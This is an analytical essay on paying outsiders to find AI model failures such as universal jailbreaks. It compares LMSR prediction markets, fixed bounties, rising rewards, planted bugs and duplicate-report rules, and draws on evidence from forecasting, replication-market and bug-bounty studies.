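The two versions are equivalent. If outcome *i* occurs, a buyer's profit is the number of shares they bought on it minus what they paid, or (*q*ᵢ′ − *q*ᵢ) − (*C*(**q′**) − *C*(**q**)). By the line above, this equals *b* ln *p*ᵢ′ − *b* ln *p*ᵢ, which is the original payment formula.

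In this version, the speculator buys 13,499 "yes" shares. The price climbs from 10 cents to 30 cents during the purchase, and the total cost is $2,513, or about 19 cents a share. If a jailbreak appears, the shares pay $13,499 and the profit is $10,986. If none appears, the shares are worthless and the speculator loses the $2,513.

To open at 10% instead of 50%, the sponsor starts the books as if it had already issued 21,972 "no" shares, though nobody owns them. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (Chen, Fortnow and colleagues, 2008) gives the sponsor's maximum subsidy as the value of the cost function before anyone trades. For these opening quantities, that is $10,000 × ln(1 + 9), or $23,026, the same maximum as before.

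### What an informed participant can expect to earn

Suppose a participant believes the probabilities are *r*ᵢ while the market shows *p*ᵢ. They expect to do best by moving the market all the way to their own belief, since a proper scoring rule rewards honesty. If they do, their expected profit is the payment for each outcome weighted by how likely they think it is:

expected profit = *b* Σ *r*ᵢ ln(*r*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ)

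The sum is the relative entropy between the belief and the price, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise.

If the speculator really believed the probability was 30%, their expected profit was $1,537, from a 30% chance of winning $10,986 and a 70% chance of losing $2,513. The finder was certain of winning, so there was no possible loss to subtract and their expected profit was the full *b* ln(1/*p*).

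Traders can expect to earn very little from small disagreements with the market. Someone who believes the probability is 12% when the market price is 10% can expect to make about $21. For small differences, expected profit grows roughly with the square of the gap, so doubling the gap makes the profit about four times as large. The market will therefore attract people who have a jailbreak, or good reason to think one is close, but it gives almost nothing to someone who spends a day testing the model and only slightly raises their estimate of the risk.

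The argument for honesty covers a single trade. Chen and colleagues note that it extends to traders who plan ahead if their private information is independent given the true outcome. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by being dishonest while everyone else is honest. Two finders who learned the same trick from the same forum post would not meet the independence condition.

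### A finder needs money to collect the reward

The formula assumes that a finder with a working jailbreak can push the probability to nearly 100%. Doing so takes a lot of cash on this contract, as the costs of moving the market from 10% show.

| New probability | Shares bought | Paid up front | Profit if a jailbreak appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 13,499 | $2,513 | $10,986 |
| 50% | 21,972 | $5,878 | $16,094 |
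| 90% | 43,944 | $21,972 | $21,972 |
| 99% | 67,923 | $44,998 | $22,925 |
| 99.9% | 91,040 | $68,024 | $23,016 |

The finder has to put up $44,998 to earn $22,925. Moving the price from 99% to 99.9% takes another $23,026 and adds about $90 to the profit. Nobody can move it to exactly 100%, because the cost grows without limit as the price approaches 100%.

A finder with less money could stop buying at 50%, which costs $5,878 and secures 70% of the maximum reward. That leaves up to $6,931 for later traders. Most of it would probably go to whoever buys first after the jailbreak becomes known.

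A finder also has to consider how the sponsor will rule. Suppose they are sure that the method works but think there is a 10% chance that the sponsor will rule it too narrow to count as universal. Their best move is to buy until the price reaches 90%, and an unfavourable ruling would then cost them $21,972. Under a bounty, they would lose the reward and the time they spent, but no money of their own. Disputes over what counts as universal happen, so many good jailbreakers would reasonably refuse this bet even though it has a positive expected value.

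The ceiling on the sponsor's loss depends on losing traders paying what they owe, so the sponsor can't let people trade on credit without a deposit. Suppose a speculator with no money pushes the probability of a jailbreak from 10% to 90%, a sceptic brings it down to 5%, and no jailbreak appears. The market maker owes the sceptic $22,513 and expects $21,972 from the speculator, so the sponsor should lose only $541. If the speculator disappears, the sponsor owes the whole $22,513, even though its loss in this outcome was supposed to be capped at $1,054. The deposits that Hanson requires prevent this strategy, which he calls "heads I win, tails I'm bankrupt". He thinks accepting only cash would be much too strict, and would let people use assets from their earlier bets as deposits too.

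That doesn't help a newcomer with no earlier bets. The sponsor could instead verify the jailbreak privately and then lend the finder the stake, since a finder whose jailbreak has been verified can no longer lose. This would be close to an ordinary bounty, except that the market price that day would set its size.

### Several contracts at once

The ceiling on the sponsor's loss applies to one market, and a sponsor will usually have more than one question. Fifty separate contracts like this one would have a combined ceiling of about $1.15 million, although the expected loss would be at most about $163,000 if the opening probabilities were right. If the sponsor keeps adding a contract for each new way the model might fail, the total loss has no ceiling unless the sponsor limits the number of contracts.

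The sponsor can also combine related questions into one market that covers every combination of answers. Hanson proves that, with a logarithmic rule, this never costs more in expectation than separate markets in the worst case, where traders end up certain of the truth. It usually costs less, because the sponsor doesn't pay twice for the same information. Suppose two models share some safeguards and each has a 10% chance of being jailbroken. If one is jailbroken, the other probably will be too.

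| Outcome | Opening probability | Most the sponsor can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Both models are jailbroken | 7% | $26,593 |
| Only model A | 3% | $35,066 |
| Only model B | 3% | $35,066 |
| Neither | 87% | $1,393 |

The combined market's expected cost is at most $5,177, compared with $6,502 for two separate contracts, and its maximum cost is $35,066 instead of $46,052. A finder whose method breaks both models collects $26,593 in the combined market. Two separate contracts would pay $46,052 because they don't account for the likelihood that a method that works on one model also works on a very similar one.

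Hanson's result is about the expected cost, but the maximum loss can be higher for a combined market than for separate contracts. If the sponsor had put the chance of a jailbreak in model A alone at 0.5%, that outcome could cost it $52,983, more than it could lose on two separate contracts. A sponsor with a strict budget should check the combination it considers least likely before opening the market.

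A combined market also lets people make conditional bets. A researcher might know nothing about whether anyone will break model A but be confident that any method that does will also work on model B. They can raise the probability that someone breaks B given that someone breaks A, and they lose nothing if nobody breaks A. The logarithmic rule is the only market scoring rule under which a conditional bet never changes the probability of its condition, in this case that someone breaks A.

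The drawback is that prices become harder to compute as questions are added. A dozen yes-or-no questions have 4,096 combinations of answers, which a computer can easily track, but thirty have more than a billion. Chen and colleagues showed that exact LMSR pricing is #P-hard in every combined market they examined, even for very simple bets such as which position a horse will finish in. #P-hard means at least as hard as counting all the solutions to some notoriously difficult search problems.

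A market maker could use approximate prices, but Chen, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) warn in *Mathematical Foundations for Social Computing* that traders may exploit the errors and cause a large or even infinite loss. The bound on the loss holds only if the prices are consistent. Hanson suggests several smaller, overlapping markets, each with exact prices. Traders can then profit from inconsistencies between the markets, but only up to the sum of the markets' loss limits. A sponsor that wants a contract for every combination of model, language and type of harm would need such methods, but one with a dozen questions about a single model would not.

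### Other market makers with a ceiling

Other market makers besides the LMSR also have bounded loss. In *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, Chen and Pennock study market makers that set prices to keep their expected utility constant, where utility measures how much each level of wealth is worth to the market maker. They prove that the market maker's loss is always bounded in two cases. In the first, utility is undefined below some level of wealth, so no trade can take the market maker there. In the second, utility has an upper limit but no lower limit, so no gain in one outcome can make up for an unlimited loss in another. The LMSR is of the second kind. A market maker that values every dollar equally meets neither condition, and its loss is unbounded.

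Two of the alternatives are useful comparisons, one using Brier's quadratic scoring rule and the other having logarithmic utility. Despite the similar name, the second behaves very differently from the LMSR. The figures below follow from Chen and Pennock's formulas, with each market maker scaled to pay $23,026 for proving a failure whose opening probability was 10%. For the market maker with logarithmic utility, they assume that its subjective probability equals the opening probability.

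| | LMSR | Quadratic rule | Logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward if the failure opened at 2% | $39,120 | $27,301 | $23,026 |
| Reward if it opened at 10% | $23,026 | $23,026 | $23,026 |
| Reward if it opened at 50% | $6,931 | $7,107 | $23,026 |
| Cash needed to move 10% to 99% | $44,998 | $27,577 | $22,390 |

With logarithmic utility, a finder who trades first gets the same reward whatever the opening probability, so a surprising finding earns nothing extra, but the finder needs only half as much cash as under the LMSR. The quadratic rule is a compromise. It pays more for surprises, although the reward levels off as the opening probability approaches zero, and a finder can move the price to 100% at a finite cost. It might be a better choice than the LMSR for a sponsor whose finders are freelancers with little money. However, its price formula can give values below 0 or above 1,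 so the operator has to restrict trades to keep prices in range.

Chen and Pennock define liquidity as how little the price moves when somebody buys a share. They prove that, among market makers with the same ceiling on losses that treat all outcomes alike, none can match or beat another's liquidity at every price. In their two-outcome comparison, the LMSR is more liquid near 50%, and the market maker with logarithmic utility is more liquid near 0% and 100%. The difference near 0% matters for rare failures, because contracts on them will trade near that price most of the time.

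### How LMSR markets have performed

Several companies and research projects have run LMSR markets. Participants mostly forecast events they could not bring about, so the results are better evidence about forecast accuracy than about whether a reward will make somebody look for a failure.

*Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) provides the best test of the mechanism. It uses data from the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. The project randomly assigned over 1,300 forecasters either to an LMSR market or to an ordinary market in which traders post offers to each other. Over 147 questions, the LMSR's average Brier score was 0.211, 14% lower than the ordinary market's 0.245. The Brier score measures squared error, from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for the worst possible.

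The ordinary market did worst on questions with fewer than 100 traders and early in a question, as Hanson predicted, although the correlation with the number of traders was weak. This result is encouraging for contracts on AI failures, which might attract only a dozen knowledgeable people.

The next season's results were less favourable to markets. Atanasov and colleagues compared the LMSR with polls, in which teams of forecasters stated their probabilities and an algorithm combined them. The polls scored slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. The choice of forecasters mattered more than the choice between a market and a poll. A market of 122 forecasters with excellent track records scored 0.173, while one with 404 ordinary forecasters scored 0.215 (lower is better). A sponsor that only wants a good probability could probably get one by polling a few proven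 forecasters, without a market maker.

The capital problem also appeared in these markets, which used play money. Each forecaster started with 10,000 play dollars, contracts paid $100, and the liquidity parameter *b* was 250 shares. By the LMSR formula, someone who staked their whole starting balance on one question could move its price from 50% only to about 66%. The elite market's prices were too cautious. When Atanasov and colleagues pushed them towards 0% or 100% with a correction fitted to the previous season's data, the score improved from 0.173 to 0.161. They suggest that a smaller liquidity parameter could also address this. For a sponsor, however, a smaller *b* also means smaller rewards.

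Replication Markets used the LMSR to predict which social science findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the study. It was part of a program funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2020) describes the opening round, in which about 217 people traded on the overall replication rates of different fields and periods. With *b* set at 100 points and logarithms to base 2, the market maker could lose at most 100 points on a contract that opened at 50%. Participants would share a prize pool of $4,320 in proportion to the points they earned, so the pool, rather than the LMSR, limited what the sponsor could lose in dollars.

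The project then moved on to individual claims. Liu, Gordon and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Markets*, report that the first of these rounds had 300 claims, 218 active traders and 1,729 trades, or fewer than six trades per claim. Because replications are expensive, researchers would eventually test only about 5% of the claims. If traders could guess which ones, they would have little reason to think about the rest. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues describe choosing the claims at random and dividing each payment by the chance of selection, so a 5% chance makes every payment 20 times as large. This preserves the traders' incentives but also multiplies the sponsor's maximum loss by 20. If the jailbreak contract were selected, the sponsor could lose up to about $460,000 on it instead of $23,026.

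*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, comparing forecasts for 3,000 papers with 37 replications. Replication Markets classified 73% of the 37 correctly. repliCATS, a rival project that used structured group discussion instead of a market, classified 68% correctly, a difference of about two papers. If the 37 were typical of the wider program, in which 49% of 164 papers replicated (Center for Open Science, *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, 2026), both projects did better than chance.

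*Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* reports that earlier replication markets were also right about 76 of 104 findings (73%), compared with 66% for surveys. But Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, point to a case where markets and surveys were both right only 50% of the time. That case involved 22 tests of whether established theories would apply in a new context. Predicting how a new model will fail may be closer to predicting the results of those tests than to predicting whether a published result will replicate.

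SciCast, another project with IARPA funding, ran a large combined market on science and technology. It used Hanson's design for linked questions, as he explained in *Announcing*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. According to slides from George Mason University (2015), it had over 10,000 users, about 800 questions and about 200 forecasts a day, or on average one forecast per question every four days. The users played mainly for points. Trading spiked dramatically when the organisers offered small cash payments for activity, whereas badges and thank-you notes had little effect. The organisers had only begun to test payments for accuracy.

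## How large must the subsidy be before outsiders will search?

The LMSR pays people for what they know, but there may be nothing to know until someone searches for a failure. Whether the payment covers the search depends on *b*. A participant expects to earn *b* times the relative entropy between their belief and the market price. Before searching, they don't know what they will believe afterwards, so they average that profit over the possible results. The average is *b* times the expected information gain of the search, and the search is worth doing if this exceeds its cost.

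### What a $2,000 search requires

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a failure exists, and the market opens at 10%. A search costs $2,000 and has a 50% chance of finding the failure if it exists, so its overall chance of success is 5%. When the market closes, the sponsor's engineers determine whether the failure exists, regardless of what the searcher found.

A successful searcher moves the market's probability from 10% to nearly 100% and earns *b* ln(1/0.10), or 2.303*b*. An unsuccessful search lowers the failure's probability to 0.05/0.95, or 5.3%, and moving the market there earns the searcher 0.0148*b* on average.

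expected gain = 0.05 × 2.303*b* + 0.95 × 0.0148*b* = 0.129*b*

To cover the $2,000 search cost, *b* must be at least $15,480, which makes the sponsor's maximum loss $35,644. A fixed prize would have to be $40,000, since the searcher has a 5% chance of winning it. With *b* at $10,000, as in the earlier jailbreak contract, a search with these odds is worth doing only if it costs less than $1,292.

| Result of the search | Chance | Market payment | Net of the $2,000 |
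|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the failure | 5% | $35,644 | $33,644 |
| Finds nothing, and no failure exists | 90% | $794 | −$1,206 |
| Finds nothing, but the failure exists | 5% | −$9,936 | −$11,936 |

The sponsor pays $2,000 on average under either design. The market has a lower ceiling only because the searcher is willing to bet that there is nothing to find, at the risk of losing $9,936. If the searcher trades only after finding something, the sponsor needs a ceiling of $40,000, the same as the prize.

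The required subsidy also depends on having the engineers settle whether the failure exists. Suppose the contract instead depends on whether anyone demonstrates the failure, and opens at 5%. A person who knows that nobody else is looking could push the probability to zero without searching and collect a small profit. To make searching more attractive than that, *b* has to be $13,585 and the ceiling $40,697, slightly more than the prize.

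Rare failures are far more expensive to search for. The table still uses the $2,000 cost and the 50% chance of finding a failure if it exists.

| Probability that the failure exists | Smallest *b* | Sponsor's maximum loss | Equivalent fixed prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $9,270 | $6,425 | $8,000 |
| 10% | $15,480 | $35,644 | $40,000 |
| 1% | $81,474 | $375,203 | $400,000 |

By the same arithmetic, OpenAI's top reward of $50,000 justifies only $250 of work on a failure that has a 1% chance of existing. All the dollar figures scale with the cost of the search. A three-month project costing $60,000, with the odds in the middle row, would need a ceiling of about $1.07 million. If an AI agent could do the $2,000 search for $200, *b* could fall to $1,548.

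### Rivals, risk and capital

The calculation assumes that the searcher has no rivals, cares only about expected dollars and has enough money to trade. None of these is likely to hold for a public program.

Suppose a second person runs the same search independently. If both find the failure, only the first to report it wins the prize, so each now has a 3.75% chance of winning and the prize must rise to $53,333. The LMSR needs a lower ceiling, about $43,800 (*b* = $19,034), if the two trade honestly and in random order, because the market also pays both of them when they find nothing.

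With many rivals, a larger subsidy can attract too much work. *Timely Information from Prediction Markets* (Schoenebeck, Yu and Yu, 2020) treats it as well known that a sponsor can scale up the rewards to cover a fixed cost of effort, and studies what happens when participants choose how hard to work. In one of its examples, the chance of finding the answer grows in proportion to effort, and only the first finder gets paid. With enough rivals, their total spending on the search equals the value of the answer, leaving no net benefit to anyone.

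Risk aversion can raise the required prize much further. Suppose a freelancer has $20,000 in savings and values every doubling of their wealth equally (logarithmic utility). They would need a prize of about $130,000, over three times the original figure, to accept a 95% chance of losing $2,000.

A shortage of capital is just as serious for the LMSR. Suppose the searcher has $5,000 to trade with after paying for the search. To make the search worthwhile, *b* would have to be about $86,000, which would cap the sponsor's loss at nearly $200,000. A searcher who found the failure could still move the probability only from 10% to 15%, and later traders could take up to $162,000 without searching. The sponsor could avoid this by lending verified finders the money to trade.

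### Scoring rules designed to reward effort

*Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2020) studies which scoring rule gives a forecaster the strongest incentive to learn more before reporting, when learning more has a fixed cost and every payment must lie between zero and some maximum. For a yes-or-no question, the best rule offers a choice of two bets that are worth the same to someone who hasn't searched. A graph of expected payment against belief is a V with its tip at the prior, the belief held before searching. The sponsor needs to know the prior, but not what the search might reveal.

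Wang and Yu (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules from Contracts to Markets*, give a formula for this rule. Applied to the $2,000 search, and shifted so that someone who hasn't searched expects to earn nothing, it produces these bets:

- The failure exists: win $20,000 if it does, lose $2,222 if it doesn't.
- The failure doesn't exist: win $2,222 if it doesn't, lose $20,000 if it does.

A searcher who picks the right bet for their result expects to earn exactly $2,000. The sponsor can lose at most $20,000, compared with $35,644 under the LMSR, but most searchers would have to risk $20,000 on the basis of having found nothing.

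If the sponsor never wants to charge anyone, it has to add $20,000 to every payment, which raises the ceiling to $40,000 and the average cost to $22,000. Li and colleagues' result implies that no scoring rule that never charges the searcher can have a lower ceiling. A plain $40,000 prize for a demonstrated failure has the same ceiling but costs $2,000 on average. So a scoring rule is a poor way to pay for search when finders can prove a failure by demonstrating it, unless participants will stake their own money.

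The sponsor also learns less from the two-bet rule than from the LMSR, because someone who vaguely suspects a failure and puts its probability at 11% chooses the same bet as someone with a working jailbreak. The two-bet rule is best only if the sponsor knows the prior. For sponsors who don't know what a search will reveal, Wang and Yu report simulations in which the logarithmic rule performs well.

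*Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) extends the problem to forecasters who dislike risk. If the sponsor knows exactly how risk-averse someone is, it can adjust the payments to restore honest reporting, and the best rule still has its kink at the prior. A sponsor will rarely know this about a stranger. Except for how they treat reports of complete certainty, the only useful rules that work at every level of the paper's risk-aversion measure pay one amount if the outcome reported as more likely occurs and a smaller amount if it doesn't. For the $2,000 search, the difference between the two amounts would have to be $40,000 even for someone indifferent to risk. A person who did no work could say "no failure" and collect the larger amount 90% of the time.

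### Surprising failures and harmful ones

An LMSR pays little for proving a failure that traders already expect, however serious the failure is. Suppose everyone is 90% sure that a determined expert can get a model to help with a biological weapon. With *b* at $15,480, the person who proves it earns at most $1,631, even though the sponsor needs the working prompt to fix the problem.

A fixed prize works much better in this case. If the search again costs $2,000 and finds an existing failure half the time, it now succeeds 45% of the time, so a prize of $4,444 covers its cost on average. The LMSR would need a *b* of $31,100. It would pay the finder only $3,277, but could cost the sponsor $71,600 if the failure does not exist.

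The sponsor could set a larger *b* for more serious harms, but this quickly becomes expensive. Finding a harmless glitch that opens at 2% pays about $39,000 when *b* is $10,000. For the biological failure to pay as much, *b* would have to be $371,000, and the sponsor could owe $855,000 if the safeguards held. Opening the market at 10% when the sponsor believes the probability of failure is 90% wouldn't help either. With *b* at $15,480, the first trader to correct the price would take $34,013 of the $35,644 available without finding anything.

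Finer contracts are more promising. If everyone expects the safeguard to fail eventually, the sponsor can ask how much expert work breaking it will take. Suppose *b* is $15,480 and one person moves the market from its opening probabilities to near certainty about the right answer.

| Expert hours needed to break the safeguard | Opening probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 10% | $35,644 |
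| 10 to 100 | 35% | $16,251 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 40% | $14,184 |
| Over 1,000, or nobody breaks it | 15% | $29,367 |

A yes-or-no contract on whether anyone will break the safeguard within 1,000 hours would open at 85% and pay a successful finder $2,516. The finer contract would pay much more, especially for showing that the safeguard is weaker than people thought.

The hours are hard to measure. A finder who spent 300 hours could claim to have spent eight and earn an extra $21,460. The sponsor could log all the work on a test account, but the finder could develop the method on another model and then need only a few minutes on the official one. A contract on the number of forbidden questions a jailbreak answers might work better, because that number is easier to check. *A Trading Market to Incentivize Secure Software* (2018) suggests futures on whether a bug will be fixed, as well as on whether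 someone will find a vulnerability.

### Do larger rewards bring more findings?

The best evidence comes from ordinary software. In July 2024, Google substantially raised the rewards in its main bug bounty program for the first time since 2013. The maximum reward for a flaw in its most sensitive systems (Tier 0) rose from $31,337 to $101,010. Rewards for the lowest tier stayed roughly the same.

*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compares the months before and after the increase, using data from January 2023 to December 2024. The data cover 957 vulnerabilities found by 487 researchers, excluding duplicates and anything connected with special grants or events. The comparison group is 367 vulnerabilities from two Google programs that had not changed their price lists.

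They measured the response as an elasticity, which is the percentage change in findings divided by the percentage change in the average reward paid. At an elasticity of 0.2, doubling the reward increases findings by about 20%.

| Type of flaw | Findings per month, before and after | Average reward, before and after | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 → 48.3 | $1,507 → $4,175 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
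| High or critical severity | 9.9 → 15.3 | $2,292 → $7,558 | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| High merit (exceptional reports) | 1.5 → 4.7 | $5,064 → $13,017 | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |
| Tier 0 | 3.0 more per month | – | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |

Google received 37% more flaws but spent almost four times as much, because it also paid the higher prices for flaws it would have received anyway. Each additional flaw cost it roughly $11,500, calculated from the averages. A sponsor that raises *b* would likewise pay more for failures that outsiders would have reported anyway.

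The increase had a much larger effect on the findings Google wanted most. Tier 0 flaws grew from about 1% of the total to about 7%, while the share from Tier 2, Google's normal applications, fell by half. But the increase affected reports of severe flaws barely more than reports of flaws in general, so the results don't show that money reliably brings in the most dangerous findings.

After the rewards rose, veteran researchers found a larger share of the Tier 0 and high-merit flaws, which suggests that the money redirected their work. The number of newcomers per month hardly changed, but a small group of them were very productive, and few had come from Google's other programs. Wang and colleagues suggest that researchers are either professionals who seek the highest rewards or people who find a flaw by chance and need only enough money to make reporting it worthwhile.

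Wang and colleagues are cautious about how much of the increase the rewards caused. Average monthly findings rose significantly, but a test for a sudden jump in July 2024 detected one only in Tier 0, not in the total. Google also launched a separate program for its cloud products in October. When they removed all the cloud flaws, the overall increase disappeared, although the increases in Tier 0 and high-merit flaws remained. The number of flaws available to find may also have changed, and so may rewards elsewhere, which they could not check.

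The elasticities are rough. There were so few Tier 0 flaws before the increase that the estimate could be anywhere from 2 to 32. The average reward also rose by 76% in the two comparison programs, where the price list stayed the same, so it can change a lot for other reasons, such as a different mix of flaws.

An earlier study of HackerOne, *Hacking for good*, appears to show that larger bounties attract few extra reports. Sridhar and Ng (2021) analysed over 50,000 valid reports from August 2014 to January 2020 and estimated that the elasticity of reports with respect to the bounty was 0.1 to 0.2 for the median program. In their main models, doubling the bounty brings about half an extra report a month to a program that typically receives four.

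This is close to Google's 0.21 for all flaws, so the two studies mostly agree. Sridhar and Ng think their figure is probably too low because they had no measure of severity. A program that pays for a few difficult flaws will have a high average bounty and few reports, which makes generous rewards look ineffective. They used statistical instruments to separate cause from effect for new programs and resolution times, but not for the bounty. HackerOne's managers told them that beginners cared least about price and the best hackers cared more, the same pattern as at Google.

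*Hacking for Good*, the earlier thesis version of the study, also found a low elasticity. But the thesis found that new programs reduce reports to existing ones, while the published article found no significant effect.

If AI failures follow the same pattern, which nobody has shown, doubling *b* would bring only a few more reports overall but perhaps many more from skilled specialists. A jailbreaker may need different skills from a software researcher, and Wang and colleagues ended their main analysis in 2024 partly because AI tools began to change bug hunting in 2025.

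### Rewards that rise with time

A sponsor using a fixed prize or an LMSR has to guess the cost and odds of the search beforehand. With a rising reward, it can leave that guess to the finders. In the $2,000 example, a reward that starts at zero and rises by $1,000 a day reaches the necessary $40,000 after 40 days. If someone can search more cheaply, they start sooner and the sponsor pays less.

Maillart and colleagues describe a linear version in which the reward after *t* days is *R*₀ + *εt*, where *R*₀ is the starting amount and *ε* the daily increase. They note that both are hard to choose without knowing how much work is needed and how many people are competing. If the reward rises by $24 a day and a rival has a 5% chance of claiming it each day, someone who has already found a flaw does best to wait until the reward reaches $480. A steeper increase attracts searchers sooner but also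 gives those who find a flaw more reason to delay reporting it.

The scheme can pay a fraction of the current reward for less serious flaws. In Ozment's illustration, a minor defect earns a tenth. But any valid report, even a trivial one, resets the reward. If the reward has reached $436, someone can collect $43.60 for a minor defect and reset the reward to $100 for everybody else.

Only a payment for a verified finding can safely rise over time. *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* (Li and Libgober, 2023) models a forecaster who searches privately over time and can conceal what they learn. Raising the payment for reporting no discovery encourages the forecaster to stop working and lie, so the contracts that produce the most work never raise it. The model also suggests that a search for a jailbreak doesn't need a complicated schedule, because when a discovery settles the question completely,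 a single report at the end can motivate as much work as any sequence of reports.

### Planting a failure for people to find

Much of the cost of motivating a search comes from the chance that there is nothing to find. In *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch*, Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske (2024) propose that the sponsor also plant a bug and offer a prize for finding it, in addition to the main prize. A dollar spent on the planted bug attracts more searchers than a dollar added to the main prize, because searchers know the planted bug exists and the sponsor can make it easy to find.

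One of their numerical examples, scaled up to a budget of $50,000, has two researchers whose search costs are equally likely to be anything from zero to $100,000. A real bug exists with probability 50% and is worth $200,000 to the sponsor. Each researcher who searches has a 50% chance of finding the bug if it exists. If the whole budget goes to the real bug, a researcher will search only if searching costs them less than about $12,100.

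By their formulas, the sponsor does better by offering about $34,000 for the real bug and $16,000 for a planted bug that every searcher will find. Researchers will now search if it costs them up to $22,200. The chance that somebody finds the real bug, if it exists, rises from 12% to 21%, and the sponsor's expected gain after paying prizes rises from $8,800 to $11,100. One planted bug is enough, and planting no longer helps once the budget exceeds about $94,000.

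The weak point is the assumption that a person either searches for everything or doesn't search at all. Someone could find the easy planted bug, collect the $16,000 and stop searching. The sponsor can make the planted bug take as much work to find as a real one, but then the subsidy attracts fewer people.

Participants also need to trust that the planted bug exists. Gersbach and colleagues suggest that the sponsor publish a cryptographic commitment beforehand, which lets it reveal the bug later but not change it. For a language model, the sponsor would also need to plant the weakness in a separate test copy, since attackers could exploit a working jailbreak in a public model.

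A planted failure could also make an unsuccessful search more informative. When 183 people found no universal jailbreak in Anthropic's 2024 bounty, Anthropic could estimate how long they had worked, but not how likely they were to find one if one existed. If most of them had found a planted jailbreak of realistic difficulty, their failure to find a real one would have been much stronger evidence that none existed.

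## Who is paid when several people report the same failure?

In a public search for failures, several people often find the same one, and most bounty programs pay only the first to report it. Zrahia, Gandal and colleagues (2022), in *The Simple Economics of an External Shock*, measured how often reports are duplicates on Bugcrowd, one of the two largest platforms that run bounties for other organisations. They used Bugcrowd's own records, including duplicate reports and private programs, and compared the same three months in each year from 2017 to 2021.

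| March to May | All reports | Valid reports | Share of valid reports paid | Average reward per valid report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 21,157 | 9,525 | 36% | About $360 |
| 2020 | 53,098 | 25,864 | 16% | $122 |
| 2021 | 30,955 | 10,195 | 36–37% | $319 |

Most of the unpaid valid reports were duplicates, which earn reputation points but no money. Some of the programs never pay, but Zrahia and colleagues found a similar pattern when they analysed the paying programs separately. In 2017 and 2018, nearly half of valid reports earned money.

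The surge in 2020 came at the start of the pandemic, when many people had lost their jobs or were on leave. The number of active researchers rose by 72%, but companies opened only somewhat more programs. Valid reports rose by 172% and paid reports by only about a fifth. Companies paid for about 700 of the roughly 16,300 extra valid reports. Crowding was worst in public programs, the only ones most newcomers could enter, where companies paid for just 7% of valid reports.

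A larger crowd finds more new flaws per duplicate when it has something new to search. *Platform Openness* (Zrahia, Markovich and Kretschmer, 2025) studied 86 Bugcrowd programs that began as private and later opened to everyone. Opening brought in about 23 extra reports a week. Six were new flaws, seven were duplicates, and the rest were invalid. That is nearly one new flaw per duplicate, far better than in 2020, probably because only a few invited people had examined these programs before. Most of the increase faded after three or four weeks.

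These figures are for ordinary software. Jailbreaks may overlap even more, since many people attack the same few models and share their techniques online.

### The risk of coming second

A prize for the first reporter has to be larger if there is a rival, as in the earlier $2,000 search. It has to rise steeply as the number of equally fast rivals grows.

| Searchers | Each one's chance of winning | Prize needed to cover $2,000 each | Chance that somebody finds an existing failure |
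|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | $40,000 | 50% |
| 2 | 3.75% | $53,333 | 75% |
| 5 | 1.94% | $103,226 | 97% |
| 10 | 1.00% | $200,195 | 99.9% |

Going from five searchers to ten nearly doubles the prize but adds only three percentage points to the chance of finding the failure. Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026), in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, include this effect in their model of who enters a bounty program. Each additional expert competes for the same prize, which lowers the expected payoff, and experts keep joining until the last one barely breaks even.

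It's harder to show that duplicates drove people away from Bugcrowd. Those who joined in the spring of 2020 sent 89% fewer reports a year later, while the three previous groups of newcomers sent 43% to 62% fewer. Months of unpaid work may have discouraged them, but they may also have found jobs, the explanation Zrahia and colleagues emphasise.

Paying only the first reporter also encourages people to submit unfinished reports. Suppose a finder has a jailbreak worth $50,000, and there is a 5% chance each day that a rival will report it. If the finder spends four days testing it on more questions and writing clear instructions, there is a 19% chance of losing the prize, which is an expected loss of $9,275. Most people would send the bare prompt immediately and leave the sponsor to do the testing. A sponsor could reduce the rush by letting finders reserve their place with a working prompt and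 take a week to complete the report.

With an LMSR, a finder can trade in seconds and write the report afterwards, so finders race to trade instead of to finish a report, but the race is just as intense. *Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) proves that whether traders rush or wait depends on how their information overlaps. Two people with the same jailbreak have a strong reason to rush.

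### Three finders and four rules

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe independently find the same universal jailbreak. Ana is ready to report it on Monday, Ben on Tuesday and Chloe on Wednesday. The sponsor has $23,026 for the reward. That is the most it could lose on the earlier jailbreak contract, where *b* was $10,000 and the opening probability was 10%.

| Rule | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the first | $23,026 | $0 | $0 |
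| Draw lots | One-third chance of $23,026 | One-third chance of $23,026 | One-third chance of $23,026 |
| Split the pot equally | $7,675 | $7,675 | $7,675 |
| LMSR | Almost $23,026 | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |

Before anyone starts searching, the first three rules offer equally fast people the same expected reward. Gersbach and colleagues assume a lottery in their model of bug hunting, where the chance of winning also falls as more people search. None of these rules stops rivals from lowering a searcher's expected reward, but the rules affect how people behave and how soon the sponsor can act.

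Paying only the first person to report a jailbreak lets the sponsor fix it immediately. With a lottery or a shared pot, reporters have no reason to hurry, but the sponsor has to keep accepting reports until a closing date. If it fixes the jailbreak before then, later reporters can no longer demonstrate it. Waiting to fix it may be acceptable for an unreleased model, but on a public one, attackers can use the jailbreak in the meantime.

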